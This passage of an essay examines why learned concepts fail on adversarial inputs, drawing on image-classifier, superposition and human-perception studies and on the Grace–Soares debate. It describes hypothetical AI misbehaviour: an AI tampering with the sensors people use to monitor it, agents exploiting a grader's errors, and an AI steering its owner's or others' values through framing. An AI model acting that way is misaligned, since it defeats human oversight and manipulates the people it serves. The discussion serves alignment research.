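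For real images the limit seems much looser. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from them on average. A network they trained made fewer errors, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average, so something other than geometry must explain why they were so close. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how concentrated real datasets are and also found that concentration isn't the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), says that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

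### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that a classifier is easy to fool because it has learned patterns that do predict the right answer but that small changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for right answers, so it does not favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

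To test this, they took the CIFAR-10 training images and chose a new class for each. They changed each image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier put it in the new class, then gave it the new label. To people, the results look like mislabelled photographs, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "frog". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

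| Training images | Right on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by a rule (every dog becomes a "frog") | 43.7% |

Guessing would get 10% right. The result with the fixed rule is the most striking, because everything people can see in those images points to a wrong answer. If the classifier had learned to label anything that looks like a dog as a frog, it would have done worse than guessing.

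Geometry alone can't easily explain how a new classifier learned to recognise real frogs from the altered images. If the alterations had only pushed images into the nearest region that the original classifier mislabels, they would contain no information about what real frogs look like. The alterations must have included patterns that real frogs have.

The same idea explains why adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others. Classifiers trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns. A theorem about distances implies that every classifier has errors nearby, but it gives no reason to expect two classifiers to share them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images and found that adversarial examples from the original classifier more often fooled the types that had learned more from those images.

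Adversarial training gives further evidence that geometry alone doesn't explain these errors. A classifier trained on altered images got 90.8% of normal photographs right and 70.9% right under attack, compared with 0% under attack for an ordinary classifier. If geometry guaranteed an error that close to nearly every photograph, no classifier could do this well under attack.

Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning the experiment. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer between models, and a classifier trained on them doesn't learn to recognise normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features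 are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some perturbations are small parts of patterns that people recognise, while others are accidents of the dataset.

So there seem to be at least two kinds of error, and they mean different things for the argument about concepts. A bug in one set of weights is the kind of stray point that the counting reply predicts. A non-robust feature is a real difference between what the model and people treat as a sign of a frog, although the sign does predict frogs.

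### Concepts that share directions

Recent work looks for a cause inside the network. Inside a network, an input becomes a list of numbers, and many researchers think that each feature the network recognises corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. If aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction, the network's reading of feature j is

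aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because an ordinary input contains only a few features. Suppose "frog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. A photograph that contains three of them at full strength adds about 0.3 to the reading for "frog". If a search finds an input that activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2, that input adds 1.0, as much as a real frog would.

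Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks where they could calculate the most effective attack in advance. Attacks found by search pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the inputs had no correlations, networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98% of attacks transferred.

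In a similar small model, Gorton and Lewis (2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*) found that more superposition made the network easier to attack and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, and they explain the relabelling experiment by proposing that attacks contain mixtures of useful features.

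The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow final layer. With two dimensions for ten classes, interference between the classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well (a correlation of 0.89), but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and that other causes exist. Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly control superposition in a full-sized network, so they used an indirect measure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence on deep networks consists of correlations in the final layer and doesn't cover the features inside the network.

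If superposition is the cause, many adversarial examples are more like misreadings than signs of wrong concepts. The network could have a good direction for "frog" and still get a high reading along it when there is no frog, much as someone can mistake a mannequin for a person at dusk.

### From pixels to tokens

Most of this theory is about images, where a search can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. In text, people can notice any token the search replaces. A gibberish prompt also doesn't have to be close to a sensible one, so theorems about distance don't directly apply to it.

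The nearest result for text is a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about changing a few pixels in an image. For a random image with n pixels, the probability that it is already misclassified or that changing at most k pixels can change its label is at least 1 − 2U_c · exp(−k²/n), where U_c is the highest probability density within the image's class. The theorem applies to text if each pixel stands for a position in a string and its range is divided into 50,257 equal parts, one for each token. If all strings were equally likely, changing 4 tokens out of 10, or 38 out of 1,000, would be enough for at least half of the inputs. But if only one in a million ten-token strings is something a person might write, U_c is at least a million and the formula gives no guarantee, even if all ten tokens can be changed. This geometric argument therefore doesn't prove that short, readable prompts have errors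 close to them.

A different calculation supports the counting reply better. Suppose that each token in each slot adds a random amount to the model's score for some answer, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that these amounts add up. The total for a random ten-token string then has a standard deviation of about 3.2. A search that picks the best of the 50,257 tokens in each slot gains about 4.2 per slot, or 42 in all, which is about 13 standard deviations above average. Ordinary testing would never turn up such a string, yet the search finds it easily, even though the scores in this imaginary model are random and reflect no concepts. Real models are less simple, because a token's effect depends on its neighbours and the gradient is only a rough guide to which token is best.

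Superposition may matter here as well. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a version of Llama 3 has only 4,096 dimensions for more than 128,000 tokens, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. A gibberish prompt might work by adding up many small overlaps. Their experiments used artificial data and images, so this remains a plausible guess for language models.

### Errors that are unavoidable can still do damage

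The counting example assumed that errors are very rare. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to find out how much of the space of images a classifier assigns to a class. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted the image until the classifier was more than 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of one class varied in only about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. The result was similar for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, whether the caption was "a photo of a bedroom" or random letters. The researchers infer that networks assign exponentially more images to a concept than people do.

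The comparison is a little unfair. The low figure describes the photographs in a dataset, but people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a grainy photograph, so the human concept covers much more than the dataset. A region with many dimensions can also be small, since even a tiny ball extends in all 3,072. But the classifier was confident about images that look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with fewer dimensions per class resisted attacks better. The number of possible images is the same for all 18, so that number can't explain why some resist attacks so much better than others.

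Even if every learned function has errors, that is reassuring only about some uses, just as a bridge is safe only below its weight limit. The reply is a fair reason not to worry about one strange string if we want to know whether a model has learned what a good outcome is. But it should worry anyone who plans to search for the outcome with the highest learned score, because one badly overrated outcome is enough to cause extremal Goodhart.

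Ordinary training may not remove such errors even when a perfect solution is available. Gilmer and colleagues started their ellipsoid network at a solution that classified every point on both spheres correctly, then continued to train it. The average loss, which training is meant to reduce, kept falling, but the worst errors grew. After 1,000 steps, their search could find misclassified points again.

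## The reply that people can be fooled in similar ways

People misjudge some inputs too, so a defender of learned concepts can reply that the argument from extensions proves too much. If one confident error showed that a classifier's concept of a dog isn't ours, then a woman who took a doctored photograph of a dog for a cat wouldn't have our concept of a dog either. But we would say that she knows what a dog is and that the picture tricked her, and perhaps we should say the same about the classifier.

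The reply depends on whether people's errors resemble those of machines. Optical illusions aren't enough to show this. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that illusions rarely look like small changes to ordinary photographs, and that nobody finds them by searching with a machine learning model. An image change found by searching for ways to fool classifiers would be better evidence if it also altered what people see.

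### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues looked for such changes with ten image classifiers. They put a layer in front of each one to blur pictures towards their edges, roughly as the eye does. They then used a search to alter each photograph until the classifiers got it wrong, without changing any pixel's brightness by more than 32 steps on a scale of 255. People could see these changes, but with enough time they could still tell what the picture showed.

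The 38 participants sorted pictures into two kinds, such as cats and dogs. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random patterns that cut short people's processing of it. Since any change might make a picture harder to recognise, the researchers also tested pictures with the same change added upside down. The flipped change altered fewer than 1.5% of answers from two classifiers that weren't used to find the attacks, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded on them 57% to 89% of the time.

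| Pictures | People tested | Did worse than on unchanged pictures | Did worse than with the flipped change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the changes had no effect, about half the participants would do worse in each comparison. The average difference between the changes and their flipped versions was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, but borderline for spiders and snakes.

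In another test, neither of the two answers was right. During a session on cats and dogs, for example, people might see an airplane that the search had altered to make classifiers answer "dog". In all three groups, they chose the search's target label more than half the time. This is probably the best result in the experiment, because a change that only made the picture harder to recognise wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

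The altered pictures affected people much less than machines, though. The classifiers used in the search got every altered picture wrong, while people became somewhat less accurate. In the test with two wrong answers, the bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Without a time limit, the altered pictures generally didn't fool them. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may be protected by slower processing, in which later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other changes, which a search on these classifiers can't find because the classifiers lack such feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

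Google DeepMind (2024) reported later experiments in which adversarial changes again systematically influenced people's judgments. In a talk on this work, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers said the bias was about 2 to 3% for changes of at most 2 brightness steps, and more for larger changes. So people respond to the same patterns as machines, but changes this small affect their judgments only slightly.

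### Wormholes between animals

A much stronger effect appears when the search uses a different kind of classifier. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested the common assumption that no small change to a photograph alters what people see in it. They used four versions of one network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training against changes of size 1, 3 and 10, respectively.

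The size of a change here means the straight-line distance between the original picture and the changed one. Each picture is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so two pictures can be at most about 388 apart. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues mostly kept their changes to a size of 30 or less, because random changes of that size don't affect what people see. A change of size 30 spread evenly over a picture would alter each number by about 0.08.

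They recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animals. When the search used the ordinary network, people's answers hardly changed. When it used the network trained against changes of size 3, about 90% of answers at size 30 no longer named the animal in the original photograph.

The researchers could also aim the search at a particular animal. At size 30, people chose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a picture of the intended animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. The researchers call these changes "wormholes" because they are short routes between pictures that people see very differently. Follow-up experiments gave much the same results at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so these errors don't seem to depend on a very short glance,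 unlike the errors Elsayed and colleagues found.

Some of the 60% may be guesswork. When the search started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although many of the pictures weren't convincing. They had only nine buttons and no way to answer "none of these", so a faint hint of a beak may have been enough to make someone press "bird". Nobody knows yet whether everyone shares the same wormholes. People also typically needed a change about twice as large to be misled as often as another network of the same type.

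It isn't clear that people who choose "cat" for one of these pictures are making a mistake. An altered photograph no longer records a real scene, so it may not show a dog just because the original did. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled people, because people who looked for longer changed their answers. Gaziv and colleagues found no such correction within 800 milliseconds. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis advises readers to squint at the pictures, or stand far away, to see how similar they are, which suggests that they still look different after a long look. A surprisingly small change may simply have turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat.

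If so, the experiment shows less about human error than about pixel distance, which is a poor measure of how different two pictures look to people. A small change in pixels can be a large change in content. Davis finds this hopeful, arguing that the adversarially trained network must be close to seeing the same animals we do, since attacks on it also work on people. This helps the defender of learned concepts more than a shared mistake would, because people and a machine agree about strange inputs that a search produced. But it helps only with networks of this type. People hardly noticed the changes that fooled the ordinary network, so that network makes errors that people don't share.

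### Guessing what the machine saw

Even when an image doesn't fool people, they may understand why it fooled a classifier. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone tested this with 1,800 online participants in eight experiments. The first used 48 abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". For each pattern, people saw the classifier's label and one taken from another pattern, and guessed which the classifier had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and preferred the wrong label for only 3 of the 48 patterns.

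People might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because of its colour. The second experiment therefore offered people the machine's first and second choices, which for the golden blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". For 71% of the patterns, people still tended to pick the machine's first choice. The researchers also ran a version that showed all 48 labels and asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. In this version, 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. People also did better than chance with eight images that look like coloured television static.

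Zhou and Firestone explain this by a distinction that people make and classifiers can't. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than like a baseball or a roof, but people don't think it is a bagel. A classifier has to pick the best label from its list, so its choice may only be a sensible answer to which label the image most resembles. On this view, some of the apparent strangeness of learned concepts comes from the rules of the task.

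Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disagreed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied a lot between participants and between images. The agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and on the few answers available. They then ran five experiments of their own, in which agreement fell to nearly chance when they controlled for the choice of images, the answers on offer and the way the images were made. This happened even with images that several networks confidently labelled the same way.

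Zhou and Firestone's comparison of first and second choices partly answers the point about colour, but only for one set of images. They also concede that people probably couldn't name the objects without seeing a list of labels, and doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon". Together, the two papers suggest that people can sometimes make sense of machine labels for strange images, but often can't. Guessing someone else's mistake is also different from making it. A teacher, for example, can often tell why a pupil wrote 7 instead of 12 without being tempted to write 7.

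### Inputs that only a machine finds alike

The experiments so far ask whether people see a difference where a machine sees one. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) turned the question round in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are things that differ physically but that a perceiver can't tell apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks:

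1. Give the network a photograph and record the activity at one stage of its processing.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it, step by step, until it causes nearly the same activity at that stage.
3. Check that the network also gives the result the same label as the photograph.

Each stage of these networks depends only on the one before it, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage. Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognise the metamer of a cat as a cat.

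People could recognise metamers from a network's early stages, which looked much like the original photographs, but their answers were close to chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This held for all ten standard image networks in the main experiments. Late metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words also sounded like noise to people who had to pick out a word. Metamers from networks trained on images without labels were no easier to recognise, so the human labels used in training don't explain the result.

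Metamers are the strongest evidence against the reply that people and machines have the same weaknesses. The networks treated an image as identical to a cat even though people don't see it as a cat at all. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as ordinary photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, the ones that best resisted attacks didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers. So Gaziv and colleagues' result doesn't show that the gap has closed, because a network can respond to small changes much as people do and still ignore differences that are obvious to us.

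A defender can reply that each person might also have private metamers, which would look like noise to everyone else. Feather and colleagues consider this and say that nobody can currently check, because making metamers requires access to the perceiver's internal activity. They do have some evidence against it. Most metamers made from a network's late layers were unrecognisable to other networks too, so the differences are largely quirks of a single network. Some changes to training and design also reduced these quirks, so a system can recognise things without having so many of them.

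If people can't recognise a network's metamers, then the network's way of representing images can't by itself explain how people recognise things. But the brain might still represent images that way in addition to other ways.

### Sentences that excite the language areas of the brain

All of these experiments use pictures or sounds. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) describe the closest equivalent for language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. They used a brain scanner to measure how strongly people's language areas responded to 1,000 varied sentences. They then built a predictor that estimates the strength of this response from a GPT model's internal representation of a sentence, and used it to pick new sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses.

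According to EL Gazette, a magazine about English-language teaching, the researchers chose two sets of 250 sentences from a collection of 1.8 million. When new participants read them, one set strongly raised activity in the language areas and the other strongly lowered it, as predicted. The response depended heavily on surprisal, which measures how unexpected the words are, and on how well formed the sentence was.

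So a search that uses a machine as a stand-in for people can find text that has an unusually strong effect on them. But the effect is on how hard the language areas work, and a strong brain response isn't a false belief or a wrong judgment. A difficult line of poetry may produce a strong response in a reader who understands it perfectly. The search was also weak. It picked 250 sentences out of 1.8 million, or one in 7,200, while a token search can choose among about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. It also chose from a fixed collection, so it couldn't invent strings of its own. The experiment leaves open whether some string of gibberish could make a reader judge a bad film review to be good.

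### Why people are harder to search

A reader probably would not be fooled by the strings that work on language models. RoBERTa has to fill in the blank after "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", but a person would probably ask what it means or assume a printing error. People notice when they are confused, and they can look again, ask someone else or refuse to answer. Most of the experiments above were designed to remove these options by showing pictures briefly and giving people a fixed list of answers.

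However, people may seem robust partly because nobody can search for pictures that fool them in the same way. A researcher can quickly compute the gradient for a network, but not for a brain. To estimate it for one person, the researcher could change each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture separately and ask about the result. At three seconds per question, a single step of the search would take about 125 hours. Gaziv and colleagues ran their searches for 200 to 2,000 steps, and even 200 steps would take nearly three years without a break. The person would also have to give consistent answers throughout.

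Researchers can look for people's weak spots with less testing on people. Gaziv and colleagues ran their search on a network and showed people only the results, and Tuckute and colleagues did much the same with sentences. *MAME* (2026), short for "multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration", uses feedback from people to guide a search for images they can't tell apart. The better a machine predicts people's reactions, the more errors a search on it is likely to uncover in people. The 90% result with animals came from a network trained to resist attacks, and the same search on an ordinary network had almost no effect. Searches on networks that predict people better might reveal unnoticed weak spots, or show that few remain.

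### Can people be wrong about their own values?

None of these experiments is about values, so the case that human values have similar weak spots rests on argument. In 2018, contributors to an online forum on AI safety debated whether human values have adversarial examples. The first writer suggested that a person's sense of what is good probably works only in a small range of possible situations and gives more or less random answers outside it. An AI that treated those answers as the person's real values and tried to maximize them would pursue something nobody has reason to want.

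Another contributor doubted this because someone comparing two completely alien situations might well be indifferent rather than rank them at random. If an argument later persuades her to prefer one, it has probably changed her beliefs about the situations, not her values. Similarly, when people can't say whether a government should spend more on schools or on hospitals, it is often because they can't predict what the money would achieve. The contributor also asked how a random ranking could be wrong, since it isn't wrong by the standard of the value system that produced it, and any other standard would be someone else's.

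The first writer answered that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values that people learn as children about familiar situations, or hold for good philosophical reasons, seem less arbitrary than a preference caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A random verdict on an alien situation is more like that preference. Philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the values that do make sense to such situations.

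The writer also accepted part of the objection. Values seem to apply to people's mental picture of a situation, and if a situation is too alien, people can't form a picture to evaluate. But then the errors could lie in how people form the picture. A charity that achieves very little may raise a lot of money because it appeals to whatever people use to judge how much good they are doing. Its donors could have ordinary values but a false idea of where their money goes.

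We can partly answer the objector's question about standards without relying on anyone else's values. As with the mannequin at dusk, a person can be wrong by her own standard if she would withdraw a judgment after learning more and thinking longer. This test works well for the charity, because most donors would change their minds if they saw the accounts. It works less well for alien situations, where her final view might depend on which arguments she hears first. Someone who chose the arguments could then choose her conclusion.

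In a related exchange, one participant expected people's quick judgments to be badly wrong in unfamiliar environments but had more confidence in explicit reasoning, which works in a world very different from the one in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures very close to their training data. Another participant replied that reasoning may also have adversarial examples, in the form of extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But both may err in the same direction, as when people want to believe something, and sometimes confidence in one overrides the other. Cults and conspiracy theories may be examples of people exploiting these gaps. If people can do this with ordinary persuasion, a much stronger optimizer could presumably do better.

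An AI might do this damage without meaning to. When its owner's values don't settle a choice, the way it describes the options to her may shape her answer, but if it never asks her, it may get stuck or choose poorly out of caution. The objector thought that a very capable AI with its owner's values would foresee this and take care. But not every owner will worry about it, and some may want their AIs to change other people's minds. Defence is then easiest for people who think their values are already complete, because they can block every outside message. People who hope to learn from others would lose that chance if they did the same.

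These possibilities weaken the charge that learned concepts are alien, since humans may have the same kind of flaw, but they also make strong optimization look more dangerous. Let H(x) be how good an outcome x looks to a person when she judges it, and V(x) how good she would think it after careful reflection. If a program searches for the outcome with the highest H, the difference H(x) − V(x) acts like the error in a learned score, and the search may end up where her judgment is most wrong. Even a model that had learned H perfectly, with no alien concepts, would reproduce all her errors. Because it would judge exactly as she does, a program could search it for those errors as quickly as it can search any other network.

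## The reply that ordinary use never reaches these inputs

People don't come across unnatural prompts by accident. Shin and colleagues needed an automatic search to find "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which no film reviewer would have typed. So someone can accept that learned concepts differ from human ones on some inputs and still not worry, because users write ordinary text, language models reply with typical text, and the concepts only need to be right about that text.

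This reply is good enough when the expected loss from errors is small. If people use a system N times, each use goes wrong with probability p, and each error causes a loss of c, the expected loss is N × p × c. A classifier that mislabels one review in a million will get about 1,000 wrong in a billion, but a wrong label on a review does almost no harm. The same error rate would be unacceptable if c were enormous. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as it was in testing, which is true only if the way people use the system doesn't steer it towards its errors.

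### Faces with noses

The best-known version of the reply is in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. (X-risk is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Grace responds to Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, which replays one perfect moment forever. She argues that it only shows what happens when someone sets a whole component of value to zero. Human faces are "fragile" in that sense too, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. She showed eight faces, not chosen for quality, from a website of computer-generated portraits that are almost never plainly misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo.

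A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace guesses that something like writing values down was the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion they had drawn from it after machines started to learn from examples. She also asks what a small but catastrophic error would look like. An AI that gave satisfaction slightly more weight relative to joy than we do doesn't sound like a disaster. People's values differ too, so leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to another person.

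Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AIs can certainly work out what a face is, but that the most face-like thing possible, by their measure, doesn't look much like a human face.

Several commenters objected that nobody makes faces that way. The website used a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. The website makes each new portrait by drawing random numbers and running the generator, so it samples faces and doesn't maximize anything. One commenter tried the closest thing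 to a "most likely face" that a generator offers by setting all the random numbers to zero, the centre of the bell curve they normally come from, and got an ordinary face.

Another commenter defended Soares, arguing that someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that a good judge would score highest, rather than the most probable one, so the judge has to be reliable even when a search optimizes hard for its score. A third commenter pointed out that Grace had never claimed that the discriminator was reliable in this way. She had claimed that a learned model of a complicated thing doesn't leave out anything important.

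Grace and Soares seem to be talking about different functions. A generator produces pictures of faces, whereas a judge, such as a discriminator, scores how face-like a given picture is. Grace has good evidence about generators, but Soares's challenge concerns judges. Nobody in the exchange reported searching for the pictures that the discriminator scores highest, though several people predicted that the result would be horrible. This is plausible because searches that raise only a classifier's score usually produce noise.

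Some commenters thought the comparison missed the point, because a very capable AI would understand human values as well as it understands chemistry, and the hard part would be making it act on them. Others answered that developers have to instil the values before the AI is that capable, so it matters how well an early system can learn them.

### The likeliest run of coin flips

Even a model with the right concept and no errors won't always produce something normal at its maximum, contrary to what Soares's challenge suggests.

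If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 in 10^23. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is 11 million times less likely, with a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 5.9 in 10^30. But there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences, and together they come up about 8% of the time. Around 97% of all runs have between 50 and 70 heads. Sampling from a perfect model of this coin will therefore in practice never produce 100 heads, even though a search for the model's likeliest sequence will always return it.

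The most probable text can also be unusual. The defender of Soares remarked that the most probable essay under a language model would be a single word or, after correcting for length, one word repeated. This doesn't show that the model has a wrong idea of essays. The list of zeros that produced an ordinary face is the most likely list of random numbers, yet random draws almost never come near it. So the most probable example may or may not look normal.

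The coin example only partly helps the defender of learned concepts. A run of 100 heads is odd, but it is a possible result, and anyone who understood the coin would agree that it is the most likely one. A better test than oddness is whether people who look at the maximum agree with the model's verdict, and they don't agree that a patch of static is a goldfish.

The inputs that most strongly activate human concepts may also look strange. One commenter expected that a picture designed to excite a particular person's face-recognition circuits as strongly as possible would be fairly eerie, and suggested that cartoon faces might be a mild example. But a person looking at a cartoon can still say that it's a drawing of a face.

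### Better than typical

Probability theory shows how sampling avoids a judge's mistakes. The chance that a good generator produces picture x when someone asks for a face is

P(x | face) ∝ P(x) × P(face | x)

The first factor is how likely x is as a picture of any kind, and the second is the score the judge gives it. Suppose the judge gives an ordinary portrait 0.99 and a patch of static 0.9999, but the static is 10^1000 times less likely to occur as a picture. A search that uses only the judge's score picks the static. A sampler that uses both factors will almost never produce it, even though the judge's score for it is just as wrong.

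Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, can use both factors, and developers can give the verdict extra weight:

log P(x) + w × log P(face | x)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and a larger w steers the output toward something more face-like. One commenter reported that in programs that plan this way, a larger w gives plans that score higher and are less realistic. This helps the defender, because developers can keep w modest.

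The drawback of sampling is that the results stay close to what already exists. The defender of Soares predicted that if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces and then used a judge to steer it towards faces, it would be very hard to get good ones. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) makes the same objection about ability in general. The face generators had plenty of faces to imitate, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance for a machine to imitate. The obvious way to get such performance is to optimize against a judge, and current judges become unreliable when developers do that. A defender of sampling answered that a planning program can retrain on the results of its own plans and gradually learn to do new things. That seems right, but "typical" would then mean typical of the program's own past plans,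 so a typical plan would no longer be guaranteed to resemble anything people had seen.

Jenner and Treutlein also answer Grace's question about small but catastrophic errors. They accept that an error that is small on every outcome does little harm, as the inequality for extremal Goodhart implies, but they expect errors that are tiny in most situations and huge in a few. Their main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine and a score learned from human approval is high. The example also weakens Grace's argument from the variety of human values, since people who disagree about almost everything else would presumably all object if they knew about the tampering.

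### When one mistake is enough

Soon after Grace's post appeared, a critic and a defender of the face analogy debated it in a recorded conversation. The critic asked whether anyone would connect the generator's idea of a face to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer and let it run. The defender said he would trust the program to draw a face even if the whole world depended on it. The critic answered that developers had trained it to draw faces, and that the danger begins with other uses. His example was the Go program AlphaGo, whose training rewarded only winning. Players who use it to study their own games find that it makes pointless moves when it is far ahead and can't handle artificial positions that would never come up in a game.

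The defender and the critic agreed that faces and values differ in an important way, because people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly at a glance but can't judge a plan for the world that way. The defender suggested training a judge to give low scores to any outcome that people are unsure of or disagree about. The critic replied that a search could still find outcomes that people confidently misjudge.

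The rest of the disagreement was about N, p and c. The critic guessed that one or two in a million generated faces would look very unrealistic, which doesn't matter because developers can see and correct each failure. The defender had expected about 70% of superintelligent AIs to aim at a worthless future, so an error rate of one in a million sounded wonderful to him. The critic wasn't reassured, because people will run many such systems on many decisions. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% after a million decisions and more than 99.99% after ten million. This calculation is the right one only if a single bad decision can do irreversible damage. The critic thought it might, though he considered a corrupted civilization more likely than a dead one.

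### Agents that don't search for their own errors

Another defence accepts that maximizing a learned score is dangerous but denies that a capable machine has to do it. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker take this view in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). They criticize designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only goal is a high grade. Such an actor looks for the grader's mistakes from the start, because a mistake in its favour serves that goal as well as a real success does.

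They explain this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could bring up a boy who values hard work, or a boy who values doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first the two boys behave alike. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans a little higher if they involve the teacher, so the boy spends less time on his work and more time near the teacher. If he became clever enough, he might find an odd gesture or string of scribbles that would make her rating extremely high, and then give up work altogether. The first boy has no reason to look for the scribbles, because a plan in which he does no work doesn't appeal to him.

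Turner and Baker expect a grader to fail against a strong enough search even if the goal is to move a single strawberry, so on this view the trouble has little to do with the complexity of human values. If they are right, unnatural prompts point to a problem with using learned concepts to grade the results of a strong search, and the problem would arise even for a concept far simpler than "good".

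They also distinguish using one's judgment from searching for its flaws. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't looking for flaws in his sense of fun. In the comments, TurnTrout adds that he rarely considers more than about three plans, and that his decisions depend mostly on which plans come to mind. An agent that can reason about its own thinking would expect a plan that fools it to turn out badly, so it would avoid the kinds of search that find such plans. Quintin Pope, who published a set of objections to Yudkowsky in 2023, belongs to the same school of thought, shard theory, which claims that capable agents trained by trial and reward wouldn't search for plans that exploit flaws in their own judgment.

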